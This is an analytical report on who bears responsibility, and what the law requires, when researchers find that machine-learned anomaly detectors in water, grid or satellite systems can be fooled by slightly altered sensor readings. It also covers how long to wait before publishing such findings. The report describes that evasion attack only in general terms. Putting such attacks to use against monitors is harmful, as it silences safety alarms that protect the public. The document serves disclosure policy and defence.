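| The finder tells only the model authors | Not looking for the supplier or operator | Not passing on the warning | Whether it kept track of the method it used | Little, unless it had made itself hard to reach |
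| The finder publishes early, and an attacker uses the paper | The timing and the amount of detail | Whether they acted on any earlier warning | How quickly it helped its customers | What it did with the time it had |

An operator that does nothing after being told is the clearest case for blame, provided that the report was understandable and some protection was affordable. If an operator instead tests the detector, weighs the risks and keeps it with extra checks, but an attack still succeeds, the operator is more like the lorry driver, who owes an explanation but may not deserve blame.

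People disagree about whether luck affects blame. Suppose two operators ignore the same report and an attacker strikes only one, bursting a water main. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that the consequences of a decision don't make a person more blameworthy, so the two operators are equally to blame. Most newspapers would blame only the operator whose main burst. Zimmerman's view is more useful for preventing accidents, because it lets people criticise an operator before one happens.

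**The operator switches off the detector, and a real fault goes unnoticed.** Here the operator caused harm by taking a precaution. It can defend its decision if it knew that its fallback would catch fewer faults and switched the detector off for a month while it installed a second gauge, but not if it then forgot about the detector for a year. Some people will still blame it for removing a safeguard that worked, while others will say that no operator should rely on a monitor it knows an intruder can mislead.

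The finder is also a cause in a weak sense, since without the report the detector would have stayed on and might have caught the fault. But as Thompson warns, being one cause among many doesn't make someone responsible for the whole outcome. The finder had a duty to report accurately but no duty to run the plant. The finder bears more responsibility if they exaggerated the danger or, without asking about the fallback, pressed the operator to switch the detector off.

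**If the finder tells only the model authors**, the operator controls the detector but doesn't know about the weakness. The model authors know about it and can decide whether to pass the warning on, but they don't control the detector. The transfer argument fails at its first premise, so the operator is not to blame for relying on the detector.

How much the authors owe is debatable. They may have given their code away and promised nothing, so a heavy duty to strangers would be unfair. But once they have been warned, it takes little effort to put a notice on the code page and write to any users they know, and it seems fair to expect that of them. Emailing the authors doesn't fulfil the finder's duty to warn unless they agree to pass the warning on.

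**If the finder publishes early and an attacker uses the paper**, the attacker is the main wrongdoer. The finder may say that somebody else would soon have published the same result, but Thompson rejects that excuse. Kiener likewise holds that a person who causes harm isn't relieved of responsibility because somebody else would have caused it.

The finder has a better defence if waiting would also have been dangerous, for example because other operators used the same method and needed to know. Reasonable people will disagree about how much that matters, especially if the operator had ignored several messages. The operator is responsible only for what it could do in the time available. In two weeks it may not be able to get a better model from the supplier, but it can turn the fixed limits back on.

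## What does the law require of operators, suppliers and researchers?

As of December 2026, the law rarely requires an operator that has been warned about a weakness in its detector to report it, though the operator may have a moral duty to act. Most legal deadlines start only when somebody exploits a weakness or an incident occurs. Before that, operators mainly have general duties to manage risk, and a warning on file makes it much harder for them to argue later that they met those duties.

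The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act distinguishes most clearly between a known weakness and an exploited one. It defines a vulnerability as "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This covers an intruder who hides a stuck valve from a real pump detector, but not a finder who fools a copy of the detector on a laptop. The operator's reporting deadline does not start if the operator never notices the attack.

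The table shows the main reporting rules for the EU and the United States.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Supplier to the national coordinator and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Active exploitation | 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation exists | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
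| NIS2 (EU) | Operator to the national response team or authority | Significant incident | 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month later | Applies through national laws |
| AI Act (EU) | Supplier of a high-risk system to the market regulator | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | No practical effect on infrastructure detectors before 2 December 2027 |
| Power-grid standards (US) | Grid company to its sector centre and CISA | Reportable incident, or an attempted one | 1 hour, or the end of the next day for an attempt | Applies |
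| CIRCIA (US) | Infrastructure operator to CISA | Qualifying incident | 72 hours | Awaiting final approval |

### When does the AI Act treat a detector as high-risk?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include space, so a satellite health monitor like the Korean one would normally fall outside it.

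*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for convenience, better performance or other non-safety purposes do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by marketing a safety-critical pump monitor as a way to save on maintenance.

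The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, several of which are anomaly detectors.

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Grid anomaly detector that supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown | Yes | None given |
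| Grid anomaly detector whose findings a person checks | No | It only adds to the information for a decision |
| Grid outage warning | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Maintenance predictor for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |
| Cybersecurity monitor for grid networks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

These examples are hard to reconcile. The two grid detectors could be the same product, because a person who checks an anomaly on the grid may well be deciding whether to shut something down. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because a false alarm would not cause an outage, but it does not discuss a failure to warn of a real one. Yet it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, because a failure could leave a possible collapse undetected.

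In all the excluded cases, other safeguards keep working if the AI fails. An operator that removes its old fixed limits therefore strengthens the case that its detector is a safety component. The cybersecurity exclusion is less satisfying, because adversarial vulnerabilities matter most in detectors installed to catch intruders.

None of these classifications is final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, before the new definition became law. A detector that protects drinking-water pressure is probably high-risk, while one that only schedules pump maintenance probably isn't.

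### What will the AI Act require, and when?

From 2 December 2027, the supplier of a high-risk infrastructure detector will have to manage its risks, document how it works and monitor it after the sale. It will also have to design the detector to resist attack, and the Act specifically mentions inputs altered to make a model err. A supplier that finds its detector does not comply will have to correct, disable or withdraw it and tell the operators.

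The operator will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the detector and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the detector as instructed may present a risk to health or safety, it must promptly tell the supplier and the market regulator, and suspend use, even if no attack has occurred.

A literal reading could force a plant to switch off a detector that catches far more faults than its fallback. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which counts a danger as a risk only if it exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An operator could argue that a detector with a second gauge beside it stays within that limit. The operator would need a written assessment to make that argument, and no court has yet ruled on it.

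Suppliers will also have to report serious incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), these include deaths, serious harm to health, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A burst main that engineers repair within a week may not count as irreversible, though the Act also covers serious harm to property. Suppliers will have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other incidents. The reporting article formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify infrastructure detectors as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

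The European Union postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. They do not cover a detector already in service before the date that applies to it, unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, the supplier and operator must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

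Routine retraining probably isn't a significant change of design, but replacing the model with a more robust one might be. This gives operators an incentive to keep a weak old model, because replacing it could subject them to the full set of duties.

### NIS2: the operator's duties today

NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems, currently matters more to most European operators. It covers energy, drinking water, waste water, transport and the ground stations that support space services, among other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, so a small waterworks may fall outside it. Because each member state writes the directive into its own law, the details differ by country.

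An operator covered by NIS2 must take proportionate measures to manage its security risks, including handling vulnerabilities, planning for continuity and considering weaknesses at direct suppliers. NIS2 does not require an operator to report a weakness that nobody has exploited. But an operator that receives a credible warning and does nothing would have trouble showing a regulator that it handles vulnerabilities.

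The operator's managers must approve these measures, oversee them and take training. They can be held liable if the organisation breaches its duties. A board that has never heard of the detector's weakness therefore has a legal problem, particularly if the company received the report months earlier.

The 24-hour deadline starts when the operator becomes aware of a significant incident. An incident can be any event that compromises data integrity, so tampering with sensor readings could count even if no pipe bursts. To be significant, it must have caused, or be capable of causing, serious disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others. Five odd readings on a test pump would not qualify, but an intruder gaining the ability to silence the monitor's alarms at a city's main pumping station probably would.

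NIS2 also requires each member state to name a national response team as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator accepts anonymous reports from finders, helps to identify and contact the affected organisations, and negotiates disclosure timetables.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: the supplier's duties

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Suppliers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024).

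For the next year, a supplier must report an attack on its detector within 24 hours of learning about it, but this Act does not yet require the supplier to fix the weakness. The reporting duty also covers products sold before 2027. The supplier must also tell affected users about an exploited weakness and any steps they can take to reduce the risk. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Even advice to turn the old fixed limits back on could count as a mitigation and start that period.

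From December 2027, suppliers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, whether or not anyone has exploited them. They must provide a contact address, adopt a disclosure policy and normally support the product for at least five years. A supplier whose high-risk detector meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so it can use the same paperwork for both.

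The Cyber Resilience Act has two important gaps for infrastructure. It applies to products that a business places on the market, so it doesn't cover a model that an operator trains for its own use. It also generally excludes stand-alone cloud services. A supplier that analyses a plant's data entirely on its own servers may have duties under NIS2 instead.

### Who pays if somebody is hurt?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older detectors.

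People who suffer injury or damage to their private property can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume either in some difficult cases. A court assessing a defect may consider cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety. If an intruder and a defect together cause the harm, the intruder's part does not reduce the supplier's liability to the victim.

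A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may limit this defence. A published paper on the weakness makes this defence much harder to prove. The manufacturer may also be liable for failing to provide a security update that was within its control, so a vulnerability report received after the sale can affect its liability years later.

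The directive compensates individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so an operator cannot use it to recover its own losses. If a flood ruins a waterworks' pumps and a neighbour's kitchen, the neighbour may have a claim under the directive, but the waterworks has to rely on its contract or other national law.

### United States: what changes after a warning?

The United States has no general equivalent of these EU laws. A person harmed by a failure at a plant would often sue for negligence, which is mainly state law. The claimant must show that the operator owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. A vulnerability report matters mainly for proving the breach, because it shows that the operator knew about the danger.

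In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the chance of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a second gauge costs $20,000 a year and a burst main would cost $5 million. If the operator reasonably estimates the yearly chance of an undetected burst at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so it can do without the gauge. If a credible report then raises that estimate to 1 in 100, the expected loss becomes $50,000, and doing without the gauge starts to look negligent. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but it explains why a decision that was reasonable before a report can be unreasonable after it.

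Operators can't excuse a failure to test detectors this way by saying that hardly anyone else does it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A warned operator can still argue that the gauge would not have caught the fault, or that a criminal's attack relieves it of responsibility. The second argument is weaker if the report described that kind of attack. Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a factory that loses only a day's water may recover nothing.

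The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, requires nothing of most operators until CISA finalizes a detailed rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the final version went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November.

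Once the rule takes effect, covered operators will have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe a qualifying incident occurred to report it, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, so the final list of covered operators could be shorter. Federal civilian agencies must already report incidents to CISA, and so must grid companies under their own sector's standards. Most other operators can report voluntarily, Mascellino notes, and what they submit can be protected from disclosure.

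Some sectors already have their own rules. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

The electricity sector has some of the strictest rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators approve and enforce them. For the more important sites, grid companies must check for new security patches every 35 days, then apply each relevant patch or plan a mitigation within another 35 days. They must also look for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months.

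These standards suit ordinary software better than learned detectors. The patching rule depends on somebody releasing a patch, so the 35 days never start for a weakness that has none. The standards also focus on computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They probably cover a model that feeds an automatic shutdown, but not one that predicts worn bearings weeks ahead.

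Water utilities have lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including the security of automated systems, and to review the assessment every five years. A utility that received a warning just after its last review could wait nearly five years to act on it without breaking this law, though it would face a considerable risk if sued for negligence.

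Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that US agencies explain how AI security fits into their existing rules. This is still good advice because a grid company can't easily tell from a standard about patches how to respond to a warning about a model.

### South Korea's high-impact systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, more than three years after the researchers reported the weakness at KARI. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy supply, drinking-water production and nuclear facilities. As in the EU, satellite monitoring is not a listed field.

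A business that offers high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, human supervision and records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. Businesses must assess in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm their assessment.

The Act mostly covers those who develop AI or use it to provide products and services. An operator that only uses a purchased detector in its own plant may count as a user, with few duties. The Act has no specific procedure for reporting an adversarial vulnerability in a high-impact system. Its fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose them for at least the first year. For a large power company, Korean infrastructure security laws and ordinary damages claims will usually matter more.

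### What legal risks does the finder face?

In these three jurisdictions, an outside finder generally has no legal duty to report a weakness. The greater concern is whether finding or publishing it was lawful.

Anti-hacking laws mainly prohibit accessing someone else's computer, or altering the data on it, without permission. Someone who downloads a published model and tests it on a public dataset does neither, so the typical academic experiment carries little legal risk. Altering a live sensor at a waterworks without permission would very likely be a crime in all three jurisdictions, however good the finder's intentions. Sending altered data to a supplier's online detector carries a risk somewhere between the two, because the finder may have permission to use the service but not to attack it.

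The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts breaking digital locks on software, with an exemption for some security research. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI.

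In Europe, security researchers' legal protection depends on the country. NIS2 encourages but does not require member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them. Belgium has gone further and protects people who find vulnerabilities if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting promptly and getting the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before they publish. Researchers who value the freedom to publish might find the need for that agreement very restrictive.

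A supplier or operator can reduce the risk with a safe-harbour promise. In the sample wording that CISA and its partner agencies published in July 2026, the supplier treats research that follows its policy in good faith as authorised and promises not to sue. If somebody else takes legal action against the researcher, the supplier will make it known that it authorised the research.

Such a promise is useful, but it covers only tests that the policy allows, and it can't bind a prosecutor. It also doesn't cover equipment that belongs to others. For example, a supplier can authorise tests of its software on the finder's own computer, but not at a customer's power plant. A finder who wants to test there also needs the operator's written permission.

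A researcher can breach a confidentiality agreement by disclosing a weakness, even without accessing a computer. CISA and its partners advise suppliers against blanket non-disclosure agreements. Operators still have good reasons to protect their data, so a researcher should negotiate the wording before accepting any agreement. A sensible agreement would keep the plant's readings secret but let the researcher publish the weakness in the method after giving the operator an agreed period to respond. It should also allow the researcher to warn the supplier and a national coordinator. Without that clause, an operator that ignored the warning could use the agreement to stop the researcher from warning anyone else.

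Whistleblower protections may not solve this. US law, for example, protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official in order to report a suspected breach of the law. A weak model is often legal, so a finder who reports one might not be protected.

Security-cleared data is riskier still, because disclosing it can be a crime. An operator's safe-harbour promise does not override state-secrecy or export-control law. The researchers in the Korean case received telemetry after KARI's security clearance and prudently published their results without the telemetry. Even a researcher who withholds the data should ask whether charts, error figures or the name of a subsystem could reveal protected information, and get the answer in writing.

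### A bought detector

Suppose a European city's waterworks bought a pressure monitor in 2025, and a finder reports in December 2026 that small changes to the readings can stop it from raising alarms. If nobody has exploited the weakness, no EU law sets a deadline for reporting it. If NIS2 covers the waterworks, it must handle the warning as part of its risk management. The supplier's duties come mainly from its contract, which may or may not require it to report such weaknesses.

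If an intruder then uses the weakness, the supplier has 24 hours from learning about the attack to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, and must inform affected customers. The waterworks has 24 hours to report it under NIS2 if the incident is significant. The supplier may not hear about the attack unless the waterworks tells it, so the contract should also require the waterworks to do so.

For a new monitor bought in 2028, by contrast, the supplier would have to deal with the weakness before any attack. If the monitor was high-risk, the waterworks might have to suspend it and notify the regulator. Until those rules apply, a buyer can write most of these duties into its contract.

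In the United States, an ordinary waterworks would have no federal deadline for reporting the unexploited weakness to CISA either. CIRCIA's rule would not create one when it takes effect, because that law covers incidents. The practical pressure would come from possible lawsuits, insurers and the utility's regulator.

### A model built in-house

If the waterworks trained the monitor itself, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because nobody sold a product. No supplier has to report an attack, and other plants that trained the same published method will not receive a vulnerability notice. NIS2 applies just as it would if the waterworks had bought the detector.

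Under the AI Act, an organisation that develops a system for its own use counts as both supplier and operator. If the waterworks developed a high-risk monitor and first put it into service after December 2027, it would therefore have both sets of duties. It could not pass the technical duties back to researchers who had only published free code. The amended Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, but it exempts those who release ordinary tools publicly under free and open-source licences.

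The waterworks could also face product liability. The new directive defines manufacturers to include those who develop a product for their own use, so a resident whose home floods might argue that the waterworks put defective software into service. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument for a detector used only in the waterworks' own control room. The resident might find it easier to claim under national negligence law.

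An American grid company in the same position would have to assess vulnerabilities in any system the grid standards cover. But no outside supplier will release a patch for its model, so the patching deadlines would not require the company to replace it.

### A university prototype at a public agency

A research prototype running at a public space agency, the arrangement closest to the Korean case, faces the fewest specific rules. In the EU, the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. That exemption would be hard to claim once engineers rely on the prototype to monitor a working satellite, but losing it would make little difference because monitoring satellite health is not on the Act's high-risk list. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive both exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, a category that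 includes most university code.

NIS2 may still cover the agency, either as an operator of ground stations or as part of central government, unless its work falls under the exceptions for defence and national security. If covered, the agency would have to manage the risk and report any significant incident. The university would usually have no such duty for the agency's system, even if only its researchers understood the model.

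Staff at a US civilian space agency would have to report an incident to CISA. Suing the agency would be difficult, because federal law protects the government from many claims about decisions that involve policy judgement. Whether keeping a doubtful detector counts as such a decision would depend on the facts, including whether a specific rule required a particular action.

No statute would clearly require the university in either case to tell the agency's engineers about a weakness that nobody has exploited. The agreement under which the agency receives the prototype should therefore require it. The agreement should name who receives warnings at both institutions and who can switch the detector off. It should also set a date after which the researchers may publish, because a public agency with secret data and no legal deadline could otherwise delay publication indefinitely.

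## How long should researchers wait before publishing?

Security researchers usually warn a supplier privately 45 to 90 days before they publish a vulnerability. These periods come from ordinary software, which a supplier can often patch within weeks. An operator may need much longer to protect a machine-learned detector that monitors a pump, and a complete fix may never arrive. Researchers therefore need another way to decide when to publish.

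### Where 45 and 90 days come from

The 45-day period is the older of the two. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses that period. CERT/CC thinks a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and a shorter one wouldn't help. It publishes even without a fix because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public themselves to force the supplier to act.

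CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires "hard changes", such as rewriting a technical standard. Its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any stated period as the start of a negotiation.

The 90-day period is associated with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had spent over a decade letting suppliers choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, suppliers had fixed 95.5% of the team's reported vulnerabilities within the 90-day deadline.

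Project Zero has changed its rules several times since then.

| Year | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wait the full 90 days even if a fix arrives sooner | Better patches, and more users installing them |
| 2021 | If a fix arrives within 90 days, publish details 30 days after the fix | Faster patches, and time for users to install them |
| 2025 | Announce within about a week that a supplier has received a report | Alert companies that build the supplier's code into their own products |

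ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes the 2020 change, and Willis (2025) describes the latest one. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a supplier that needs slightly longer than 90 days can get 14 more, but the deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability.

The 90-day deadline was still in use in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 reports from that year as closed, with a median time of 42 days. Six reports were overdue, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

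### What the academic conferences expect

Many weaknesses in learned detectors first appear in academic papers, so conference rules also affect how long researchers wait. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 2025 rule of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The symposium's committee considered 45 to 90 days of warning before publication consistent with researchers' ethical obligations. It would consider a longer period only in exceptional situations, for example if the affected parties showed convincingly that the vulnerability was previously unknown and that protecting everyone would take more time.

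The current call for papers no longer includes that range. For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors to disclose vulnerabilities by the rebuttal deadline, when they answer the reviewers' questions. The same rule applied to the 2026 symposium. In the *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* call, the two rebuttal deadlines were 53 and 59 days before the final papers were due. The minimum warning therefore stayed within the old range, except for authors who posted an early version online, which the symposium allows.

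USENIX Security, another leading conference, expects researchers to report a vulnerability privately as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. USENIX explains that an adversary might find the same vulnerability, and that the responsible party may need time to develop a mitigation. The rule sets no date for publication. The 2027 call for papers refers authors to the same guidelines.

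Authors who need more time can ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the conference opens. In the first 2027 cycle, final papers are due on 14 January, and a held paper would appear on 11 August. That delay of about seven months might be enough for a waterworks to install a second gauge.

### Leaks and independent rediscovery

A longer embargo gives an operator more time, but CISA and its partner agencies warn in their July 2026 guidance that it does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the vulnerability independently. A leak, even an accidental one, also becomes more likely as more people know about the vulnerability. The agencies tell suppliers and researchers to adjust embargoes together, for example to allow for testing a fix.

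Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, partly because of leaks. CERT/CC is more willing to share and may warn critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. CERT/CC's practice suits learned detectors better because the operator is often the only party that can reduce the risk quickly.

Project Zero believes that attackers regularly find the same bugs as its researchers but doesn't give a rate. Two well-known estimates date from 2017, and neither covers learned detectors. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private stock of undisclosed software vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used public records for browsers, Android and other software, and estimated a yearly rate of 15% to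 20%.

A weakness is probably easier to rediscover in a published detector, because anyone with the detector's code and suitable data can try standard attacks, as the researchers in the Korean case did. An outsider is less likely to know which plant or satellite uses the method. A long embargo therefore hides the details of an installation better than it hides the general weakness.

### Why infrastructure needs more time

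Engineers may have to wait for a power station's yearly maintenance shutdown to fit a new sensor, while a phone can install an update overnight. They also have to test the change, because a mistake could stop the plant. Some equipment stays in service for decades, and nobody can send a technician to a satellite like KOMPSAT-2.

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) acknowledges part of this problem. Repairing an embedded device may require new firmware or physical replacement, and neither is likely to happen quickly, if at all. CERT/CC expects that people will need to rethink common assumptions about disclosure timing for such devices.

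Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware and software, and argues that this has encouraged hardware makers to invest in faster mitigation. It has made ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors.

Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed vulnerabilities only partly applies to infrastructure. Project Zero says a typical report gives attackers just one piece of what they need, which is also true of a paper on a learned detector, since the attacker still has to reach the sensor data. But the defence also depends on a patch usually arriving soon after a missed deadline, and there may be no patch for a detector. Project Zero adds that attackers who do use published bugs prefer those that take little extra work, such as design flaws, and a weakness in a learned detector is closer to a design flaw than to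 a coding mistake.

### Thirteen years of talks about train brakes

The radio link in US end-of-train devices, though it involves no machine learning, shows how long a warning can go without a remedy. The link connects the locomotive to a device at the rear of the train that can apply the brakes. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that the link does not properly verify who sent a command, so an attacker could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA first published the warning on 10 July 2025 as CVE-2025-1727.

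Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found the problem in 2012 while doing research with ICS-CERT, a predecessor of CISA. SecurityWeek reports that Smith and ICS-CERT then spent several years trying to get the Association of American Railroads to fix it, but the parties never agreed.

Smith thought the danger was serious and, according to CyberInsider, said an attacker would need as little as $500 of equipment. SC Media reports Smith as saying that the railways' association would not act unless somebody proved the attack in real life. Proving it would have been hard, because a real test would interfere with a train's brakes, and a researcher can't lawfully do that without a railway's permission.

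CISA took a position between the two. Its acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, acknowledged that the rail industry had known about the problem for over a decade, but said an attacker would need access to the tracks, detailed knowledge and specialised equipment. In its advisory, CISA noted that the association was pursuing new equipment and that nobody had reported an attack.

According to OODA Loop's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry agreed in 2025 to replace roughly 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear devices, starting in 2026. Smith did not expect the new systems to be ready before 2027. It is unclear whether the prospect of publication led to the agreement, since the agreement and publication came in the same year.

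Publication seems to have helped identify the affected equipment. Within ten weeks, CISA had removed one manufacturer from its list, added another and listed many specific devices. Publishing might similarly help a finder who doesn't know which operators use a published detector.

The railways went 13 years without a known attack, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that waiting was safe. Even if the chance of an attack had been 1% a month, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of no attacks in that time.

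### How a deadline changes a supplier's behaviour

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice of deadline. In their model, a public body decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and a supplier decides when to release a patch. A simplified version needs four quantities:

- *T* is the month of publication.
- *M* is the month in which the patch arrives.
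- *C* is the supplier's cost of producing the patch, which is higher if it hurries.
- *L* is the users' loss from attacks, which grows if the patch is late, especially after publication.

The public body wants to minimise the total cost to society, *C* + *L*. The supplier bears only a share *λ* of its users' losses *L*, so it minimises *C* + *λL*. Because *λ* is less than 1, the supplier tends to release the patch later than would be best for society.

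An earlier deadline makes lateness more expensive for the supplier, so it works faster. But if the supplier still misses the deadline, attackers know about the vulnerability from the deadline in month *T*, and users have no protection until the patch arrives in month *M*. The best deadline balances the faster patch against that exposure. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch, and that the public body can set a shorter period if some users have workarounds.

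Workarounds are especially important for infrastructure, because a fallback may be the only remedy available within months. A deadline can push an operator to prepare a fallback, but it can't produce a patch that nobody knows how to make. A deadline may also add less pressure if the operator built its own detector, because it already bears more of the loss than an outside supplier would, though not all of the town's loss.

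### A worked example

Suppose the chance of an attack on a pump detector is 1% a month while the weakness is secret and 5% a month once it is public. If the finder publishes at month *T* and the operator has protection at month *M*, the total chance of an attack before then is

1 − 0.99^*T* × 0.95^(*M* − *T*)

If the finder publishes at month 3 and the publicity leads the operator to install a second gauge by month 9, the total risk is about 29%. If the finder stays silent and the operator doesn't install the gauge until month 24, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. Staying silent is safer in this case, even though the operator installs the gauge 15 months later.

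Publishing is safer only if protection would otherwise take more than about 34 months, because one public month carries about as much risk as five secret ones. Three secret months followed by six public ones therefore carry roughly the same risk as 33 secret months.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk if published at month 3 | Risk if silent until month 24 | Publishing is safer if silence delays protection beyond |
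|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 21% | 34 months |
| Chance while secret is 2% a month | 31% | 38% | 18 months |
| Chance once public is 3% a month | 19% | 21% | 21 months |
| Protection arrives at month 6 after publication | 17% | 21% | 18 months |

All these monthly chances are invented. The 2017 rediscovery estimates correspond to roughly 0.5% to 2% a month, but they describe ordinary software, and someone who rediscovers a vulnerability may not attack anyone. A finder can use this method to see which assumptions the decision depends on, but not to calculate the right publication date.

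The best option, which the example also leaves out, is a private warning that leads the operator to install the gauge by month 3, before anything is published. The total risk is then only about 3%. Researchers are therefore likely to do more good by helping the operator's engineers than by arguing about the publication date.

However, the example covers only one plant. If 20 others use the same method and nobody has warned them, they have no reason to install protection unless the weakness is published. Some might stay unprotected for much longer than 34 months, which strengthens the case for publishing.

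### Has AI made long embargoes obsolete?

AI tools now find software vulnerabilities much faster than people could a few years ago. The security expert Himanshu Anand argued in May 2026 that the 90-day period rests on assumptions that no longer hold, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports. One assumption is that the finder is probably the only person who has noticed the flaw.

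*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers some theoretical support for this argument. Its model implies that disclosure can be the best policy only when it is easy for a hacker to search for unknown vulnerabilities, and AI makes that search easier. In the model, however, the supplier discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, which may not exist for a learned detector.

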